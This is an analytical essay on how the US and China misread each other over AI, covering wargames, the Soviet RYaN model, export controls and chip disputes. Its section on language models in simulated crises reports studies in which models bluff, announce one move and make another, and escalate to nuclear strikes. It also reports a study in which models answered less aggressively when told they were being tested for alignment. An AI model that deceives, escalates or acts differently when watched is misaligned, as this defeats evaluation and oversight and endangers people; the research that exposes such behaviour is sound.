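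DeepMind had an American owner, but it was based in London and had built AlphaGo to play a game. The researchers may therefore have exaggerated Washington's control over the laboratory, which would fit Jervis's finding that observers see a rival's conduct as more centrally planned than it is. But they were partly right, since much of what DeepMind learned from AlphaGo could help with military planning, and the US government could hope to buy such expertise. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A Chinese analyst who treats American laboratories as partners of the state has better evidence for that view now than in 2016.

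American leaders also encourage this reading when they talk about winning. In July 2025, the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. Three days later, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. In March 2023, five months after Washington imposed broad controls on chip exports, Xi Jinping had already accused Western countries led by the United States of trying to contain and suppress China. These speeches are weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders believe than the military researchers' writings, because Li and Xi were also trying to win over other governments and the Chinese public.

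The two governments' official documents leave plenty of room for suspicion. Swaine points out that the American *National Defense Strategy* of 2026 says the United States does not want to dominate or humiliate China, and refers to a "decent peace". It also calls for a strong defence along the chain of islands from Korea to Southeast Asia and for a balance of power that favours the United States. A Chinese reader can take either part as the real policy. Swaine thinks Washington and Beijing still rely on worst-case assumptions about each other.

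How threatened Beijing feels depends on three beliefs: that AI can bring a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is about to gain one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten China's survival. Patell and Guest observe that Chinese leaders may doubt any of these. If a Chinese planner puts their probabilities at 50%, 50% and 40%, the chance that all three are true is 10%. American reassurance that halved only the last probability would lower that chance to 5%. Patell and Guest conclude that modest reassurance may be enough while these doubts last. By the same reasoning, each American boast about a coming decisive lead makes reassurance harder, because it raises the first two probabilities.

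### How American observers read China

Many American officials and advisers treat Chinese companies much as the Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind. They have some reason to, since Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology. But the policy's existence does not show that it works, or that any particular company takes part.

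China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Americans have often cited this as a plan for dominance. In November 2024 the first recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was to develop AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The commission described China as a rival in a race to AGI.

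*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that there is little evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence for a decisive advantage, and that Americans who act as if it were could start the race they fear. Chinese policy gives this argument considerable support. The "AI Plus" plan that China's cabinet issued in August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through industry, science and public services. It aims for more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

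The evidence on the other side comes mostly from companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has long said that AGI is the company's goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further, presenting a path to superintelligence and plans for heavy spending on data centres. The Chinese leadership has also shown interest. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to attach importance to developing general AI and to preventing its risks.

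Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a strong case against the idea that China has a secret crash programme, for which no good public evidence has appeared. The argument is less reassuring about the future. Chinese companies that stay within months of the American frontier could give Beijing very powerful systems even if it never sought them, and a government that wanted only useful applications in 2025 can change its mind. Americans would be seriously mistaken to treat China's present policy as a bid for dominance, but they cannot assume that the policy will last.

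### Exercises with human players

Since no government has yet faced a crisis over AGI, researchers have had people simulate one. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, players represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, and try to develop "radically transformative AI". A game typically has four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

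Companies usually sided with their own governments, forming national blocs. Players regularly stole one another's models or technical secrets. When they agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they often deceived one another and struggled to build trust. The side losing a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Fighting over Taiwan sometimes came earlier but did not usually decide the game. But teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so some players who used force may have been less far behind than they feared.

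The researchers have become much more worried about direct military conflict. They also now think an agreement that guarantees the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments is critical to a good outcome. Such a guarantee is meant to address the commitment problem more than misreading.

The findings come from what three lead facilitators recalled in structured interviews with an independent interviewer. They are good evidence of the kinds of things players do, but not of how often real governments would do them. The game also assumes that transformative AI is within reach and is partly meant to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so it may attract and encourage people who take a race seriously. The facilitators found that even American citizens had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Most would presumably find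 it even harder to think like the leaders of a foreign country, yet such games need to capture how countries misread each other.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a more tightly scripted scenario in which participants advise the American president. They first hear from the intelligence agencies that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learn that a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and wants government support.

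Participants disagreed about how to respond to the same reports. Those who thought AGI would give whoever got it first a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to hold back Chinese progress or speed up American progress, while those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Much of the disagreement that one might expect to come from beliefs about China thus came from beliefs about the technology.

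Participants recognised this problem and wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a claim of AGI was true and what advantage AGI would bring. But they were told that the Chinese programme existed, so the scenario could not test whether they would have detected a real programme or imagined one that didn't exist. It also could not test how Beijing would have interpreted their response.

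### The Soviet computer that measured danger

Governments were already using computers to interpret their rivals during the Cold War. In early 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, used a program to compare the overall strength of the two superpowers and concluded that the Soviet Union was losing. That May the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, launched an operation called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Soviet officers abroad were to look for signs that the United States and its NATO allies were preparing a surprise nuclear strike. In London they were to count the lit windows at the Ministry of Defence at night and watch for unusual blood-donation drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who spied for Britain, later said that his colleagues did not believe in the danger but still reported the alarming signs Moscow had asked for.

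In a top-secret 1990 report to the White House, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described a computer model run by a special KGB unit. The model was supposed to measure the balance of power objectively, so that Moscow would know when the Soviet Union had become so weak that it might need to attack first. It combined more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*, which quotes the board's finding that Soviet leaders were "highly dependent" on it during the war scare. The model scored Soviet power relative to American power, which was set at 100. The KGB thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 or above and in critical danger below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

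People had chosen the score's elements and their weights, so it was less precise than it looked. More importantly, the KGB used it to judge American intentions, although it measured relative strength. The designers had assumed that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead. When the Soviet economy faltered, the computer therefore showed a growing danger of American attack, even if American intentions had not changed. The program relied on the logic of preventive war, and no new data could have corrected that assumption because it was part of the model.

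In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its officers practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, advised against raising the American alert in response. Raising it would have looked to Soviet observers like the preparations for attack they were watching for. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later judged his decision right but lucky, since he did not know how worried Moscow was. Its report concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

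Historians disagree about how close the danger was. Simon Miles argues that RYaN was still unfinished in 1983 and that Soviet leaders did not really expect Able Archer to turn into an attack. If so, the computer did less harm than the board feared. Even so, the episode is good evidence that a government can build its fears into a machine and then treat the machine's output as independent confirmation of them.

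On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, a Soviet early-warning system made a simpler error when it registered sunlight on high clouds as the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a false alarm because he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He waited for other evidence of a launch, and none came. Petrov could check the warning against his own idea of how an American attack would look, but nobody could check the score of 45 in the same way.

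### Language models in simulated crises

Today's AI systems can give reasons as well as scores, and researchers have begun to test how they interpret a rival. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 simulated games, 329 turns in all, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash competed as the leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

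At least one accident happened in 86% of the games, and the opponent had no way to tell it from a deliberate move. Some models tried to take advantage of their own accidents by letting the opponent think they were reckless. The models mostly predicted each other well in games without a deadline. But GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression, and it attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had announced to poor self-control, though Claude's notes show that this was often deliberate. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating nuclear attack, although a simulated accident made at least one of these attacks more severe.

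No model chose even a minimal concession in any of the 21 games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. In one game, Claude correctly identified a spiral of mutual fear and chose to de-escalate, as Jervis's theory advises. In another, it identified the danger just as clearly but escalated massively.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, note that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games, but argue that this is evidence about language models and says little about human leaders. They suspect the models' training texts are the cause, because nuclear strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat, and governments deliberately exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons.

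*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers a different explanation. League and Dawson put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and let them set their own goals and describe any move they liked. The players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They went to nuclear war only when League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version only a few times and changed more than one feature of Payne's design, so they don't claim to know which change mattered. But if they are right, the danger depends partly on what officials ask for, and a minister who asks a model how to win may get much more dangerous advice than one who asks how to end a crisis.

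*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, measured the advice models give instead of how they play. It used 151 scenarios with fixed lists of options and varied the country and the wording. Eight models answered each version five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. The share that recommended actual nuclear use was always below 2%.

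All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not in others. An official who asked once would see a confident recommendation and not know that a second try might have reversed it. The answers also varied with the country's name. In otherwise identical situations, the share of nuclear options, averaged across the models, was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy, as Jensen and colleagues acknowledge, but it means that a country's reputation can change how a model interprets the same facts.

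Even small changes in wording or language can affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to decide whether the only nuclear-armed side in a fictional dispute should strike, and varied only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 and collected 12,800 ratings. The average fell from about 21 to about 7 when the prompt began with one sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. The models also gave less weight to the chance of victory. A government that tells a model it is being tested for safety may therefore approve a model that is more willing to start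 a war when officials use it than it was during the test.

None of these experiments closely resembles a real government at work. Chupilkin's scenarios give only five facts, each as "low" or "high". Jensen and colleagues leave out options such as asking for more information, and have no human answers to compare with the models'. Other experiments do include human experts. In one from 2024, cited by Payne, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but those models are now old. The newer results show instability more consistently than aggression, since League and Dawson's players kept the peace until they received a different goal.

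### Would officials believe the machine?

Unstable advice is dangerous only if people act on it. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Even if a person makes the decision, an AI system may still have shaped what that person believes about the enemy.

In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries use machine advice. Participants had to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, whereas officials have training, colleagues and more at stake. But many senior officials probably have the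 same modest knowledge of AI as the participants who relied on it too much.

Officials may also misread why a rival automates its forces. In experiments with British members of parliament and the public, Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz found that nuclear threats were more credible when an automated system would carry them out, because leaders would find it harder to back down. A government might automate its forces to make a threat more believable, and its rival could see this as preparation for war.

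There is also a serious case that AI could reduce misreading. The accurate forecasts in Payne's games without deadlines lend some support to Kreps's hope that AGI will help governments predict a rival's reactions. Panda and Reddie reject language models as substitutes for human players, but think they could help those players think through an opponent's likely responses. The American team in Swaine's simulation could have used a model to consider how a moved carrier would look from Beijing. A tired analyst could also use one to generate five innocent explanations for a new data centre, including some the analyst might not raise for fear that being wrong would harm their career.

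These benefits are most likely when officials misread a rival through lack of imagination. They are less likely when the rival is hiding something, since even a better interpreter depends on the evidence it receives, and the rival can use AI to plant false evidence. The benefits also depend on how officials use the advice. Officials can judge how uncertain a reading is by asking the same question many times, in several languages and from the rival's point of view, and seeing how much the answers disagree. If they ask only once, under a deadline, and word the question as though the rival is hostile, the answer may repeat their assumption in more fluent prose, much as the KGB's computer did.

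## Export controls, sanctions and retaliation

Governments that fear a rival's AI have mostly responded with economic measures. The United States relies on export controls, which ban the sale of listed goods, software or services abroad or require a license for it. China has replied with export controls, mainly on minerals. Both countries also impose tariffs and sanction named companies. Governments use these measures more readily than an attack because they are cheaper and easier to reverse. However, they affect far more civilians than a strike on a laboratory would.

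### How a supply chain becomes a source of pressure

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, 2019) explains how states use trade networks to coerce others. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because banks join the payment system that other banks already use and chip designers prefer the factory with the most experience. A state gains power over the network if a hub falls under its laws and it has agencies that can enforce them. It can then watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or shut a rival out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of the paper's examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. American officials used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

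AI chips depend on even fewer hubs. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and American companies also sell most of the software for designing chips. Washington applies its export controls to many foreign goods made with American technology, so a factory in Asia that uses American tools can lose access to them if it supplies a customer Washington has restricted. China's hub is earlier in the supply chain. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets for car motors, robots, missiles and chipmaking machines. China dominated this industry for decades, but it passed a general export-control law only in 2020 and has since built a licensing system that resembles the American one.

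This kind of leverage shrinks with use, because a customer that has been cut off once will look for other suppliers. China is building its own AI chips, and in July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in an American rare-earth producer. A government that expects to lose its leverage has a reason to use it early, much as a declining state has a reason to fight early.

### Expected trade and present trade

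Liberal thinkers have long argued that trade makes war less likely because both sides would lose by fighting. Realists reply that a state that depends on imports feels vulnerable and may use force to secure them. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Dale Copeland argues that a dependent state has good reason to keep the peace as long as its leaders expect trade to continue. If they expect to lose that trade, they see less to lose by fighting, as Japan's leaders did in 1941.

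Suppose a state gains 10 points a year from trade while it lasts, but would lose 6 points a year if trade were cut off, because it has built factories that cannot run without imports. If the state puts the chance of a cut-off at *q*, the expected value of depending on trade is 10(1 − *q*) − 6*q*, or 10 − 16*q*. At a 10% chance this is 8.4 points, and at 50% it is 2. Above 62.5% it is negative, even if present trade has not changed. If deeper dependence raised the loss from a cut-off to 20 points, the break-even chance would fall to one-third, so pessimistic expectations become more dangerous as dependence grows.

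Copeland's theory has two weaknesses. Historians can measure trade more easily than expectations about trade, and a government may cut off trade because it already expects war, in which case the lost trade is a result of the conflict. Nuclear weapons also make war a poor response to lost imports. If the United States and China came to expect less trade with each other, they would probably first stockpile goods, look for substitutes and retaliate.

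### Military aims and economic effects

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It justified the controls by citing China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. But the chips have both civilian and military uses. If, for example, one in 20 would have gone to military work, a ban on all of them would block 19 civilian chips for each military one.

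American officials have also described broader aims. Three weeks before the 2022 controls, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. But in April 2023 the treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, said such measures were not meant to stifle China's modernisation. Chinese officials could cite either statement as evidence of American intentions. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the controls since 2022 as an effort to limit the compute Chinese companies can get for frontier models, "for military and civilian purposes".

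The Trump administration added a commercial motive and stated it openly, so Beijing did not have to guess at it. In July 2025, after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the idea was to sell enough to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found such remarks insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

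### Four years of controls and countermeasures

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Complains to the World Trade Organization in December |
| May–October 2023 | Extends the controls to chips Nvidia had redesigned for China | Bars the American chipmaker Micron from critical infrastructure; requires licences for gallium, germanium and some graphite |
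| December 2024 | Restricts high-speed memory and lists 140 more companies and other bodies | Bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs sharply; requires licences for the H20 | Raises tariffs; requires licences for seven rare earths |
| May–August 2025 | Stops sales of chip-design software, then lifts the ban; allows the H20 again | Speeds up some rare-earth licences; discourages purchases of the H20 |
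| September–October 2025 | Extends controls to affiliates of listed firms; threatens 100% tariffs; suspends the affiliates rule | Announces far-reaching rare-earth controls, then suspends them |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allows sales of the more powerful H200 | Holds up imports of the H200, then approves some |
| August 2026 | Has recently restricted imports of advanced robotics equipment and power inverters | Tightens drone controls and blacklists six American organisations |
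| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to chips through foreign data centres | Threatens countermeasures but keeps earlier ones suspended |

The US government has repeatedly changed its rules on selling Nvidia's chips to China. After the 2022 controls, Nvidia designed slower chips for China, and a year later the government restricted those too. Nvidia then designed the H20, but from April 2025 it needed a licence to sell it there. The government agreed to allow sales in July and then asked for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump approved the H200 in return for 25%. By the American rules' measure of processing performance, the H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20, which the government had blocked eight months earlier. H200 shipments had stopped again by late November 2026, and Tao quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying that companies that had planned to run models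 on the chip would have to think again.

These reversals help explain why Beijing, after demanding that Washington allow the chip sales, discouraged companies from buying the chips. A company that builds its systems around the H200 loses more from the next ban than one that has switched to Huawei's chips. In Copeland's terms, permission that Washington may withdraw within months increases current trade but does little to raise expectations of future trade.

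### The clash of autumn 2025

In mid-September 2025 American and Chinese negotiators met in Madrid, and on 19 September Trump and Xi had a friendly phone call. The two governments had paused most of their new tariffs, and Chinese officials expected both sides to avoid new restrictions before the leaders met at the end of October.

On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its controls to any company at least 50% owned by companies on its main blacklists. It said it was closing a loophole that had let listed companies buy American goods through subsidiaries. China's commerce ministry immediately condemned the rule and later said it affected thousands of Chinese companies.

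Washington probably misjudged how Beijing would take the rule. The press had reported plans for it since May, it covered listed companies from every country, and the US Treasury had long applied a similar ownership test in its financial sanctions. The rule looks more like the result of a long bureaucratic process than a move timed for the talks. When China retaliated, Trump wrote that its hostility "came out of nowhere". He may have been exaggerating, but if he had seen the affiliates rule as a deliberate test of China's strength, he would have expected a response. Beijing seems to have treated the rule as a decision by the whole American government to break the truce.

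On 9 October China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. It would generally refuse military users and judge applications case by case if the materials were for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. The commerce ministry said the controls protected national security, were not a ban and would not stop legitimate civilian trade. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called them a "power grab" over global supply chains.

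China's controls look much more deliberate. Beijing published them in several detailed notices on the first working day after an eight-day national holiday, ten days after the affiliates rule. Officials had probably drafted much of the package earlier and were waiting for an occasion to use it. They also copied Washington's practice of claiming authority over foreign goods. But Beijing may have misjudged how widely the controls would cause alarm, because they threatened German carmakers as much as American missile factories. Three days later, the commerce ministry published a long explanation stressing that eligible applicants would get licences.

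Trump threatened on 10 October to add a 100% tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, along with export controls on "critical" software, and questioned whether to meet Xi. American share prices fell almost 3% that day. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. It said it did not want a tariff war but was not afraid of one, and it did not threaten a matching tariff. On 14 October it imposed sanctions on five American subsidiaries of a South Korean shipbuilder, and both countries began charging port fees on each other's ships.

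By this point the two governments were knowingly testing each other's strength. Trump's deadline for the 100% tariff fell just after his planned meeting with Xi, which left time to bargain. On 12 October Trump wrote that things with China would be fine, and five days later he admitted that such a tariff was not sustainable. If Beijing had fully believed the threat, it would have had to prepare to lose most of its trade with the United States. Its limited response suggests that it correctly read the threat as a bargaining move.

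Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year and cut one of its tariffs on China from 20% to 10%. China suspended its new rare-earth controls for a year and promised to buy more soybeans. Each government could say that its pressure had worked. But both had called their controls necessary for national security, then suspended them within weeks as part of a deal. That gave each side a reason to treat the other's next security measure as a bargaining chip.

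The affiliates rule also covered Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars, because its Chinese owner was on an American blacklist. On 30 September the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions, citing bad management. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers in several countries began to run short of chips. The Dutch government denied acting for Washington, but court documents showed that American officials had told it in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to be exempt from the coming rule. Beijing therefore had evidence of American influence, even if the Dutch reasons were genuine.

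Misreading explains the start of the clash better than its later steps. If Chinese officials had seen Washington's internal files, they might have concluded that nobody had planned the affiliates rule as an ambush. But thousands of companies would still have been losing American supplies, and China would still have had a powerful means of retaliation that it had never fully used.

### The remote-access rule and the Shenzhen meeting

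A year later Washington again issued a major export control shortly before Trump and Xi met. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they could not buy at home. It took effect on 19 November, the day the two leaders met in Shenzhen.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies based in the United States are exempt from this second requirement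 if they report on their shipments, so an American-owned data centre in Malaysia can get chips more easily than a Malaysian-owned one. The bureau also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, while the largest training clusters have more than 100,000 chips. A Chinese carmaker or bank could cross the threshold without training anything close to a frontier model.

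The bureau's reasons are mainly military. It says the computing power could be used for weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, among other things. It exempts the recommender systems of online shops and social media companies because they don't pose the same threat, which is a real attempt to separate civilian from military use. But the rule identifies customers by where their parent company is based, and it is meant to "undermine" their ability to train advanced models with American chips, whatever the models are for. Following an executive order, the rule also uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" throughout, so a restriction on ordinary AI chips reads as an attempt to keep China from getting superintelligence.

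John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, described the purpose more bluntly in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He said that the best American AI chips were "not for sale to our foremost enemy" and that the rule would help protect the American lead.

The rule also gives Washington information, because data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns their customers, and American companies must report what they ship to the five countries. These requirements are examples of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. They could reduce Washington's uncertainty about rented computing power, which makes China's AI strength hard to estimate, but they would also give Beijing more reason to suspect Washington's intentions.

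Beijing responded quickly. Its foreign ministry called the rule coercion and an overreach of American law into other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also called for settling the dispute through consultation, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. Both ministries complained that the rule broke with what the two leaders had agreed, much as Chinese officials had about the affiliates rule.

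Unlike in 2025, American officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response when they announced the rule, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Beijing also had less reason to dismiss the rule as the work of one agency, because the bureau wrote in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also leads the trade talks with China, had spoken to his Chinese counterpart by video ten days earlier.

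The timing nevertheless has a domestic explanation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Congress was about to investigate how Nvidia's chips reached China, and the administration wanted to close loopholes first. Chinese officials would probably have been wrong to assume that Washington had timed the rule to weaken Xi's position in Shenzhen, but they had good reason to think that Washington would accept that effect.

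Xi and Trump avoided the dispute in public when they met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne reported that the Chinese account did not mention chip controls, rare earths or the trade truce. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi wanted "concrete action" on what the leaders had already agreed. The main trade results came from earlier meetings. They were a new Board of Trade, which first met by video on 13 November, and a plan for each country to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

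Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That is a weak basis for expecting trade to continue, because Trump's term ends in January 2029 and Republicans have just lost control of Congress to Democrats who also want tighter chip controls. The two governments agreed in Busan to suspend their measures for a year, but the latest extension of that truce lasts only two months. The truce also leaves much of the control system in place. Ma notes in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) that Beijing has suspended restrictions on 16 American organisations but still requires Chinese exporters to get licences to sell them dual-use goods, although the commerce ministry promises to approve applications that meet its requirements.

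About a week after the Shenzhen summit, Washington proposed new tariffs on 14 economies, including China. The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) puts the increase at 15 to 20%. The two governments start from different baselines. The US Supreme Court struck down most of Trump's tariffs in February, so American officials can describe the new ones as replacements, while Chinese exporters, who have paid less since then, will see an increase. Ma reported in *US urged to fully implement consensus reached by two countries' leaders* (2026) that the EU and Japan also objected, which makes it harder for Beijing to see the tariffs as aimed mainly at China.

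Washington also exempted the goods in the $30 billion plan. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry noticed the exemption and asked to put the plan into effect soon, while reserving the right to retaliate. Washington gave up little by exempting the goods, but Chinese officials understood the exemption as a sign that the bargain still stood.

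By early December Beijing had not carried out its threat over the remote-access rule, but this does not prove that the two governments now understand each other better. China's rare-earth shipments were already far below their level before the trade war, so it was still applying pressure without announcing anything new. It has also retaliated over smaller matters. In August, in response to a series of restrictions by the US communications regulator, it tightened drone exports, opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, and suspended some American factory inspections. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry called these steps "overall restrained". Beijing may be saving its rare-earth controls to answer a more damaging US measure, or for the weeks after the truce expires on 10 January. Foreign data centres that already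 serve large Chinese customers have until 17 February to get a licence, so the remote-access rule has not yet had its full effect.

### The smuggling dispute around Nvidia

Smuggling gives Washington a reason to tighten its controls even when Chinese policy has not changed. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls, Mollman reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Nvidia is investigating Megaspeed but has found no proof that it smuggled chips into China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The US Justice Department is also investigating.

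Senators of both parties demanded stricter controls. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records that the committee named the hearing "Protecting America's AI Advantage". The name again suggests that the controls protect a commercial lead as well as national security. Four days before the hearing, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that Washington would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

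The American and Chinese governments can each misread chip smuggling or the controls that follow it. American officials may take smuggling as proof of a plan directed from Beijing, but a trader can make a large profit on a banned chip without any orders from the state. Chinese officials may see each new American control as part of a plan to contain China, when it may be a response to an embarrassing court case or hearing.

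### Do the controls slow China's AI?

The controls have made computing power scarce in China. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, run into technical failures and gone back to Nvidia's for training. More recently, several Chinese analysts quoted by Tao accepted that tighter controls could constrain the training of frontier models. One of them, Xiang Ligang, said the most advanced chip-printing machines were still a bottleneck.

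The controls have also created a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. The Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon now sell chips that can handle many inference tasks, which involve running models that have already been trained. Programmers have adapted widely used open-source software so that DeepSeek's V4 Pro runs on Huawei's chips. China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, increased its monthly capacity by about 10% in the year to September 2026, but this figure covers all its chips and is weak evidence of growth in advanced ones.

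It is hard to tell how much of this growth the controls caused. China was already subsidising its chipmakers heavily before 2022, and earlier American sanctions on Huawei had shown the danger of relying on foreign suppliers. But subsidies alone had not persuaded Chinese AI companies to give up Nvidia's better chips. They did so because of the controls and Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips.

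Export controls can slow a rival at first and help it later, as an example with invented numbers shows. Without controls, a country imports 90 units of computing power a year and makes 10, and its own production grows 20% a year. With controls, it imports only 30 units, but its production grows 60% a year because its companies have nowhere else to buy.

| Year | New computing power without controls | With controls |
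|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 104 | 56 |
| 4 | 111 | 96 |
| 5 | 115 | 135 |
| 7 | 126 | 298 |

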